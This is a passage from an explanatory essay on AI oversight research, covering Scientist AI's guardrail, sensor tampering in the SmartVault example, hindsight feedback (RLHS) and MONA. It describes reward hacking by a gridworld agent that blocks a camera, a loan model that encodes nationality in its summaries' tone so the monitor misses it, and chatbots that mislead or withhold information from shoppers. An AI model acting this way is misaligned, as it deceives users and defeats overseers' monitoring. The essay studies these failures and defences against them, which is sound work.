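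Forecasts of plans are harder to score, because a plan has a result only if somebody carries it out, whereas the bank's month passes whether or not anybody reads the forecast. To score a sealed forecast of a plan, the overseer would have to approve the plan without seeing what the AI expected it to do. She could do this with plans she is willing to approve without a forecast, but then the AI would never be scored on the dangerous plans for which she most needs one.

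## Can a predictor be built that has no stake in the outcome?

Scoring rules and sealed forecasts try to correct the incentives of a forecaster who has a stake in the outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a predictor with no such stake, because nothing that happens after it answers can affect its training. Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

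A predictor with no stake in the outcome would be something like a climate simulation, which gives the same forecast whatever people will do with it. A good predictor still has to forecast what liars and schemers will do, and what its own published answers will lead to, but it should not choose those answers to bring about any particular result.

Bengio and his co-authors think today's AI systems pick up unintended goals in two ways. They learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and then developers reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI changes how developers label the text and what they are allowed to reward.

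### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

A language model learns to continue text, so it tends to answer a question about the diamond with what a person might write. Bengio and colleagues would first turn the training text, much of which is false, into true statements about who made each claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The claim is false, but the training data would record that the society made it in 2025, which is true.

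Such a record is called a "communication act" and includes the source and date. A different syntax marks facts, which may come only from direct measurements, program output, or proofs. Almost everything else, including claims in scientific papers, counts as a communication act.

This leaves few labelled facts about human affairs. To teach the predictor to answer factual questions in this area too, the training includes "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever somebody claims X. The predictor must assign this statement a probability without being given the answer. Another learned component, the Explainer, generates further explanations, such as "the speaker wanted to sell something". The predictor does better in training when its explanations account for the records.

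Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a witness would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After one witness makes the claim, its probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

If one witness's testimony gives a claim a 75% probability, a second, independent witness raises it to 90%. If the second witness only copied the first, the probability stays at 75%. A predictor that models where claims come from should therefore not give a rumour a high probability just because a thousand websites repeat it.

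The same calculation, applied to everything in the data, gives the target of the training:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, and *D<sub>n</sub>* is the set of *n* records. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, which should favour causal models with short descriptions. *P<sub>n</sub>* is the Bayesian posterior, which gives more weight to causal models that explain the records better. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a dataset this large, so developers train a neural network, *Q*, to approximate it. The training objective is zero only if *Q* matches the posterior on every question.

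A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the quality of the approximation, and never on what the answers will cause.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The central rule is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as subtler selection, such as trying two versions on real users and keeping the one that made fewer errors.

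A predictor gets no training reward for a forecast that causes a bank run if its training data was fixed before anyone read the forecast. Developers may later record the bank's failure as an ordinary observation and use it to train a new predictor.

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. It learns to treat a published forecast as set from outside and to answer questions such as "What happens if the system publishes 10%?" If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm.

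Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the chance the predictor publishes, provided this is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is perfectly accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to position 10 by publishing 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

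But left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts must be mirror images too. At each position *z*,

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

Steering towards 10 breaks this rule, because the predictor publishes 75% both at 5 and at −5. Steering towards 0 does not break it, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. A partly trained predictor will also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so the proposal requires it only of the training process. The researchers admit that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how the symmetry relates to the plain-language rule.

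The rule also restricts the people who run the training. A company that replaced its predictor whenever customers disliked the results would be selecting predictors by their consequences, even if its training algorithm followed the rule. Commercial developers may find this hard to avoid.

### A plan at the guardrail

A predictor without goals will answer dangerous questions just as it answers harmless ones. The design therefore adds a guardrail, code that uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would increase harm and blocks it if the increase is too large.

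In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user describes a plan and asks whether it will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the plan a 55% chance of working. Before releasing this number, the system estimates a 30% chance that releasing it will cause harm. It also estimates the chance of the same harm if it releases nothing. Releasing the number would raise the chance of harm too much, so the system instead returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

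The comparison uses log-odds. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *H* is the harmful event, the guardrail computes

$$\Delta = \text{log-odds of } H \text{ if released} - \text{log-odds of } H \text{ if withheld}$$

and refuses if Δ reaches a threshold α. LawZero gives no figure for the harm if the system withholds its answer. If it were 10%, Δ would be −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the release.

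The same test can apply to actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The system would estimate the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and compare them with fixed limits before allowing the installation.

Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare disasters. Raising the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.03% gives a Δ of 1.10, which the threshold of 0.5 would block, while raising it from 50% to 55% gives only 0.20, which would pass. If a thief is already at the vault and doing nothing means a 90% chance of losing the diamond, a plan that leaves an 85% chance of losing it also passes. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice and note that other cases need a separate analysis.

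Small increases can also add up. Suppose a system takes 100 steps, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05. Every step would pass, but if the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5, which turns a 0.1% risk into about 13%. The safety argument therefore holds only if the whole series of approved steps is safe under the ideal posterior, which developers would have to check or assume for each use.

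Somebody also has to describe the harm. The description can be in ordinary language, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that vagueness should make the system more careful. If the description has several plausible meanings, the predictor should give a less certain answer, which will probably lead to a refusal.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training never reaches the ideal posterior, so developers will always use a predictor with some errors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem puts a bound on the chance that training produces one:

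$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both terms are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that the predictors in each band score about equally well on the training objective. *R*<sub>shell</sub> measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band.

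If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training made dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, the product of those two limits. The overall chance is a weighted average of these shares, so it cannot exceed that product either.

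The proof assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists, and the bound is useful only if the product of the two terms is small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this without proving it. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. They suppose this would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be

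$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper presents the figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the argument for a tiny *R*<sub>shell</sub> depends on the mistakes being nearly independent, and a network's answers all come from the same weights. One flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, *R*<sub>shell</sub> would be around one in 1,000. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors match common patterns of error.

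*C*<sub>bad</sub> may be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a network easy to train also makes it underestimate some harm. Nobody can compute either term in practice. Developers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores, and finding many would show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is large, though finding none would not show that it is small.

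The definition of "dangerous" measures harm using the ideal posterior. A predictor that misses a hazard therefore does not count as dangerous if the data contain too little evidence for even the ideal posterior to indicate that hazard. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact.

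The method for labelling text is unfinished too. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, rather than an absolute guarantee.

### "The diamond is in the room"

For the SmartVault, the overseer would use the syntax for facts to ask the predictor for the probability that the diamond will still be in the room after a plan. The answer helps her only if the predictor treats the sentence as a claim about the diamond rather than the picture of it.

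The labelling does help with wrong labels, which reward a reporter for repeating people's mistakes. If a fast screen fooled someone into thinking the diamond was safe, the data in Scientist AI would record only that she *said* it was safe. The predictor can explain her statement by the screen, and it isn't penalized for giving a low probability to the diamond being there.

The data should also stop the predictor from taking "the diamond is in the room" to mean "the camera shows a diamond". Human writing includes many forged paintings, doctored photographs and glass jewels. A predictor that confused objects with their appearance would have trouble explaining why a jeweller called a stone worthless or an insurer refused to pay. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to fix the meaning of a factual statement in this way. The diamond's presence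 in the room can explain the camera picture, the reading on a scale and the guard's report, so it should be the shortest explanation for all three.

The sentence could also mean "a thorough investigator would conclude that the diamond is in the room", and this reading is harder to rule out. The predictor already needs a model of human beliefs to explain what people write, so this reading may add little complexity. People have often discovered that an earlier belief was false, and the predictor can learn from records of this that truth differs from what people believed at the time. But no records exist of tampering that no investigator could ever discover. In those cases, the predictor could behave like the human simulator while using the syntax for facts.

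Raw measurements might help, since a scale responds to weight whether or not anyone believes the diamond is there. They would help only if the predictor used the same variable for the diamond's location to explain the scale's reading and to answer the overseer. Bengio and colleagues hope it will, but they call this an assumption that developers need to test.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of these statements might drift. He suggested checking them against what a normal language model would say. This might catch crude errors, but a normal language model has learned what people would say, so the two would also agree when people are fooled.

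Bengio also argued that the overseer does not need all the information the predictor has. With enough data and computation, he expects the predictor to be right whenever it is confident, although it may answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out. She could then reject any plan unless the predictor was confident that the diamond would be safe. For uncertain events, she could ask whether the probability under the ideal posterior falls within some range, which has a definite answer. But this protects her only if "the diamond is safe" means the same thing in the predictor's answers as it does to her. If it instead means "an investigator would conclude that the diamond is safe", the predictor can be confident and correct even when the vault is empty.

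Some knowledge might also be impossible to put into words. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the ELK problem. But they argue that a hidden process with its own aims would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to distort many safety answers in a coordinated way, and their theorem suggests that such coordination is unlikely.

That answer works better for the chatbot than for the vault. The argument for rarity concerns harms that need many errors or very large ones, but the owners can lose the diamond through a single wrong approval. A planner's search can find such an error because of the optimizer's curse, even if the predictor has no aims. Almost any imperfect predictor could then be dangerous, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> would not be small.

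Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that defending a guardrail against a completely adversarial agent is hopeless, because there will always be some way past an imperfect one. He proposes training the planner and the guardrail together, as one network, and stopping the planner from optimising where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. LawZero is still developing this version, and the 2026 theorem does not cover it. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had already questioned whether a guardrail could guarantee safety if the agent hides its goals.

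### Criticism and experiments

The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the 2025 version of the proposal, partly because a system with no goals can still recommend dangerous plans. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to block such answers, but that depends on whether the predictor can recognise the harm.

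The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what by passively reading data. This is the problem with the defence that the owners used only after police warnings. An experiment would solve it, but Scientist AI does not run experiments during training. One commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people are mostly right when they write about causes, so text contains much of what a system needs to learn them.

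In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio answers that the training data can include records of actions by any person or AI, along with what followed. A separate system could also use the predictor to choose informative experiments. This seems reasonable for familiar actions, but it helps less with plans unlike anything anyone has tried, which are the plans the overseer most needs help with.

There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed language models' internal activations at one sentence, and models with 8 to 32 billion weights could often identify which sentence it was. The result bears on whether models can detect that they are in training, but it does not test Scientist AI. When LawZero announced the safety theorem in July 2026, it proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions but reported no results.

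Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two kinds of test that LawZero plans. It could train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It could also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and labels. This would cost much less than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, because the existing model might already have acquired goals. The team has found that most of the open models it tried score worse on standard benchmarks after any further training, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to measure whether the new training reduces ability.

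These experiments could show that the method makes models less deceptive on questions whose answers people can check. To test the SmartVault case, researchers would need examples of tampering that they know about but that no human could discover from the training data.

### World models that people can read

Another way to avoid relying on a learned predictor's honesty is to write down how the world works and prove that a plan is safe according to that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out this approach, which needs a world model that describes the effects of actions, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks whether a plan meets the specification in the model. The result is a numerical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

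Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the diamond leaves the room within an hour, and the plan is to lock two doors. The model states that each lock fails at most 2% of the time and that a thief has to get through both doors. If the locks fail independently, the risk is at most

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%, and the verifier approves the plan. If a single power cut could open both locks, the most the model can guarantee is a 2% risk, and the verifier rejects it. The overseer does not have to follow the plan or trust whoever proposed it. She has to read the specification and decide whether she believes what the model states about the locks.

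In this kind of model, people define the diamond's location as a variable, so nobody has to work out how a neural network represents "in the room". A fake picture does not satisfy a specification about the diamond. However, the guarantee covers only what is in the model. If the model leaves out the roof, the proof remains valid even if a thief comes through the roof and steals the diamond.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though not the whole world, and to exaggerate the danger where that is feasible. This may be manageable for two doors, but for a plan that sends several thousand signals to actuators all over a building, the model would need to include whatever the plan exploits, perhaps the heat of a motor or a fault in a camera's software. The model's builders could stay safe by assuming that any untested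 combination of signals might do anything, but the verifier would then reject the very plans that people cannot judge for themselves.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such world models as a research goal and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio objects to the specification. A verifier needs a formula that gives 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and he considers this essentially impossible to write for matters that involve people and society. Scientist AI uses a description in words instead, which requires trusting the predictor's understanding of those words.

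The largest attempt to build the verified kind of system, Safeguarded AI, has changed course. Dalrymple designed the programme, which is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA (2025) planned a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model and safety specifications with AI components that propose plans and produce guarantees for them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop those AI components because general AI systems were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

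The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million meant for training AI models has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on using gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

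Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's code already describes much of what it will do. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, proven to work, that would protect connections between power stations or water systems. A proof covers every possible input, so an AI has less room to cheat than with a set of tests. The same approach might have caught the database migration that silently dropped a rule between two tables, since a database's rules are already written in a formal language.

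Ammann wants to extend such proofs to systems that mix software, physical machinery and neural networks, such as the controls of a power grid. AI agents would do most of the work of writing models and finding proofs, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. People would still have to examine the specifications and assumptions, because even a correct proof guarantees nothing about the real system if it rests on a false assumption. So the programme is also paying for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

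Such tools may help an overseer read larger models, but there is still a limit to how large a model she can read. If only an AI can write a model detailed enough for the SmartVault's strangest plans, and that model is too large for her to check, she has to trust the AI's description of the world instead of its forecast.

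## Once there is a forecast, what should people judge?

Even an overseer who fully trusted her predictor would have to decide what to judge. She could judge the result it forecasts, as the SmartVault's owners do, or each step the AI wants to take. If the important effects are decades away, she may be unable to judge either. Two experiments from 2025 compared judging results with judging steps and led to nearly opposite advice.

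### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A customer who rates shopping advice right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced her guess. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such immediate ratings can mislead when the consequences come later.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy, hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulation of the advice's consequences before rating it. In their main task, a customer chooses among three products and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot has a table of features and prices. The customer cannot see the features, so she must ask about them, and then she buys something or leaves.

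A large language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 of these choices for each task. The model chose right after the conversations when giving immediate feedback, and after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement when giving feedback with partial hindsight.

The researchers scored the customer's real benefit, *U*, like this:

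$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. Another chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table did not give the television's resolution.

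Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
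| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. The study was a fairly easy test, because the purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The simulated raters do seem to have been realistic, since the language model chose the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios of a separate check.

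Training with partial hindsight also led one chatbot to leave out information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and because its racks were adjustable, the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain. By the formula, her benefit was 770/950, or about 0.81, and she never learned that she had overpaid. A rater who sees only the consequences of the chosen option can't tell whether the customer missed a better one.

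### When the AI simulates its own results

It may seem reckless to let an AI supply the simulation by which people judge its advice. Liang and colleagues argue that it can be safe if the simulator never sees the conversation. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind after talking to the chatbot and *s* the facts about the product. Her immediate rating depends on what she now believes about the facts, *b*, while a rating with hindsight depends on the simulator's beliefs, *W*:

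$$\text{foresight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)] \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}[U(s, z)]$$

Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what she buys. But by talking to her, the chatbot can change only *b*, not *W*. Suppose it convinces her that a television has a 95% chance of being suitable, while the simulator gives it 20%. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 but the hindsight value is −0.6, so the chatbot no longer gains from the lie when it is judged by hindsight.

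The researchers tested this by using the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the large model, but customers' average benefit was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

This is encouraging for an overseer who has to rely on an AI's forecasts, but the protection is narrow. The chatbot's arguments cannot distort the simulator's forecasts, but training can still teach the chatbot to recommend whatever the simulator already overrates, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The argument also fails if developers reward the simulator for approval. The television example is also an easy case, because a television's resolution is simple to forecast.

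*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to society. Language models predict the long-run social consequences of advice, and developers use the predictions to improve the answer or retrain the model. The paper reports substantially better alignment, but errors in predictions about society are much harder to notice than errors about a television.

It is also unclear how far ahead a rater needs to look. Liang and colleagues prove that if each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the rewards at each step span a range *R*, then judging two options by only their first *N* steps misstates the difference between them by at most

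$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1 - \gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, this limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. It shrinks only because the formula gives late events little weight, so it offers no such guarantee to someone who cares as much about a disaster in fifty years as about one tomorrow.

### Approving each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping later results out of the reward altogether. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent tricks that take several steps, such as disabling an alarm now to steal something later.

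Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step *i* that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow:

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\right]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with *A<sub>i</sub>*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help:

$$r_i + A_i$$

The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, because a step gets no credit for the later rewards it makes possible, but the approval is far-sighted because the overseer thinks ahead. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that she expects to be useful. It gains nothing by disabling the alarm unless she approves of that step.

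Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a small version of sensor tampering. On a four-by-four grid, an agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box there. The agent can block the camera's line of sight with a box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected.

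The researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent was trained to optimize. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Neural networks showed the same contrast, averaged over ten trials. A network that began by always blocking the camera also learned to stop under MONA, so the method can remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent reproduction using the released code, confirmed the contrast between the trained networks.

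### What the agent gives up

The agent that blocks the camera can earn nearly 2 points, and the one that behaves as intended earns less than 1. Using MONA therefore lowers the measured score by about half here, but the lost points come from blocking the camera, which the designers didn't want.

A second test measured the same kind of loss with a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first summarised each application without mentioning nationality, while a monitor checked the summary. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, earning 1 point for a correct decision and losing 1 for a wrong one. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always revealed the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses pointed to it only 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality was

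$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored well above that, because it learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor rarely flagged a problem. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

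In both tests, MONA lost only points that the agent should not have earned. The loss could be more serious on real tasks, because an agent trained this way also fails to learn excellent strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably have marked it down.

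The SmartVault's plan of several thousand signals would do no better, because the owner cannot see why any one signal helps. She has no reason to approve each signal, so the agent never learns the plan, whether the plan traps the thief or fakes the picture. Approving plans step by step therefore nearly amounts to refusing every plan that people can't follow. The researchers suggest MONA mainly for systems much more capable than current ones, or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They do not recommend it for current systems.

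Filan (2025) asks David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, whether the method could produce AI that is smarter than people. A theorem in the original paper gives a partial answer. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. An agent that always picks the step with the highest total of immediate reward and approval then earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. It may do better, since people can often recognise a good move they would not have thought of.

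### The overseer becomes the forecaster

MONA leaves later results out of the reward, but somebody still has to predict them. In the camera test, the researchers calculated the approval from a program that already solved the task in the intended way. They showed that good approval can steer an agent away from a tempting but unintended solution, but they did not test whether a person could provide that approval.

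The researchers tested less accurate approval by adding random errors to it. The agent often failed at the task unless it was trained over a longer time horizon, which made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without the agent blocking the camera. But the researchers could find that horizon because they knew which trick to look for, and an overseer who didn't know would have to guess.

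The overseer could get help with the forecast from a research team or a prediction market. This allows more ambitious plans, but she would again have to trust a predictor. In the loan test, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary's tone and correctly predict a high score. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

Using a simulation instead of her own judgement can also undo the protection. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of a model made the decision, and the researchers used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because the fixed model responded to the tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against hindsight feedback for future superhuman systems and prefer foresight combined with other methods for catching bad individual steps.

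The loan test and the shopping experiment are consistent. In the shopping experiment, the simulated outcome included the fact the customer cared about, so it exposed the lie. In the loan test, the simulated outcome was a score that ignored how the model had reached its decision, so a better view of the outcome only rewarded the trick. Judging by hindsight seems better when people would recognise a bad result and the AI could not easily fake a good one. If tampering might produce a good-looking result, the overseer has more reason to judge the steps.

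When the overseer judges each step, the agent still gains by misleading her about that step. If she lets the agent explain each step, she may understand more, but the agent also has more chances to persuade her. She can make the steps smaller until she can judge each one properly, though for a very capable AI they might have to be very small.

### Plain questions about a strange future

An overseer could not judge some results with either approach. Suppose a plan leads, centuries from now, to a planet full of an unfamiliar form of life. People today may lack the concepts to tell whether that life matters morally, so they could not decide whether to approve the plan even with a perfect description of the planet.

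Christiano and colleagues propose that an overseer should ask only plain factual questions about a predicted future, such as "Is this person alive and unharmed?", and should not try to judge broader ones, such as "Is this a good civilisation?" ARC calls the factual questions "narrow" and wants an AI to answer them honestly.

The AI's answers can use a person's own concepts even when the AI has better ones. In one example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI has learned about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI may answer that miasma was present, since the word refers to whatever usually makes people ill together. That answer would be clearly wrong if someone had poisoned the guests.

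Christiano and colleagues think narrow questions may be enough because safety is a modest goal. If AI systems keep people alive and free to become wiser, those people can answer the harder questions later. Borderline cases should also be rare in a future that is going well. If nobody can say whether the people in a forecast are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the overseer can reject the plan.

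### Handing the decision to a later self

Even if people refuse to judge the distant future, the AI still needs guidance about it. In ARC's proposal, each person judges only about a day ahead and leaves everything later to someone she trusts, usually herself the next day.

Suppose the AI can lock the owner's front door tonight or leave it open. She asks plain questions about herself tomorrow in each case. With the door locked, she has slept and eaten. With it open, somebody has stolen her food and she has missed a meal. She prefers to hand over to the woman who slept and ate; call her *H*<sub>1</sub>. The AI then predicts whom *H*<sub>1</sub> would choose as her own successor, by asking the same kind of question about the next day. This gives *H*<sub>2</sub>, who chooses *H*<sub>3</sub>, and so on. At the end of a long chain, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person would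 like best:

$$H_{n+1} = \arg\max_{h} U_{H_n}(h) \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} U_{H_{\text{last}}}(a)$$

Here *U*<sub>*H<sub>n</sub>*</sub>(*h*) is how much *H<sub>n</sub>* likes what has happened to the possible successor *h*. The whole chain exists only in the AI's forecasts, so nobody has to live through it before the AI acts tonight. Any member can also choose a different person, for example because she is about to die or knows somebody wiser.

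*H*<sub>3</sub> would know little more than the owner, since only three days separate them. After thousands of handovers, the last person might have learned enough to have a sensible opinion about the strange planet. The AI could hardly predict that opinion, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. It can be fairly sure that later people will be unhappy if they find themselves dead or powerless. Its best course is therefore to keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and leave their options open.

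The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans.
- People can accept AI systems that mostly wait for them to work out what is good.
- The AI can reason about human wishes at a basic level and answers plain questions honestly.
- The people in the chain are sensible enough to choose good successors.

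The first assumption seems the most doubtful when AI systems compete. An AI that keeps its owner safe and waits for her decisions may lose to one that does neither. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as capable as its rivals could match them, because those rivals also have to plan for future copies of themselves. Even then, an AI that gathers power to hand over later will look much like one that intends to keep it. The overseer would depend heavily on honest answers from the AI to tell them apart.

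### Small errors in a long chain

Every handover is a chance to choose slightly badly. If each one has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake that nobody later corrects, and the mistakes are independent, a chain of three succeeds 99.7% of the time. A chain that covers ten years has about 3,650 handovers, and the chance that all of them go well is

$$0.999^{3650} \approx 0.026$$

or less than 3%. If the risk per handover were one in 100,000, the chance would be about 96%. The figures are invented, but they show how reliable each choice would have to be.

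Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make choices today that shape who they will be tomorrow, and that nobody has a better way to become wiser. Their proposal lets people be as cautious as they are now, with an AI helping to bring about the tomorrow they prefer.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfection, but the AI searches through thousands of possible tomorrows for the one that looks best. That search can find the rare successor who seems healthy and sensible on every plain question but has changed in some way the questions don't cover. Ordinary life, which involves no such search, is much less likely to produce that successor, so the daily risk may be higher with the AI than without it.

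### Manipulation that never looks wrong

The paperclip advertisement is a change of this kind. The woman who watches it is alive and well on each of the following days, so every plain question gets a reassuring answer while her values slowly change. A virus that gradually altered someone's values would also pass this check. Narrow questions are not meant to detect such influences.

Christiano and colleagues suggest using the rarity of successful manipulation. Suppose the woman could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements that seem equally harmless to her today. The AI predicts what she would think of a world full of paperclips after each one. After 999 of them she dislikes it, and after one she loves it. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, the average is

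$$\frac{1 - 999}{1000} = -0.998$$

and the plan fails. She does not have to know how the advertisement works or even that anyone is trying to manipulate her.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer. People need to breathe a particular mixture of gases to think clearly. If a slightly different mixture slowly drove them mad, and the AI averaged over many possible mixtures, sanity would look like an abnormality caused by interference. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions close to those in which humans evolved. This requires judging which changes matter, and they admit the details are far from settled.

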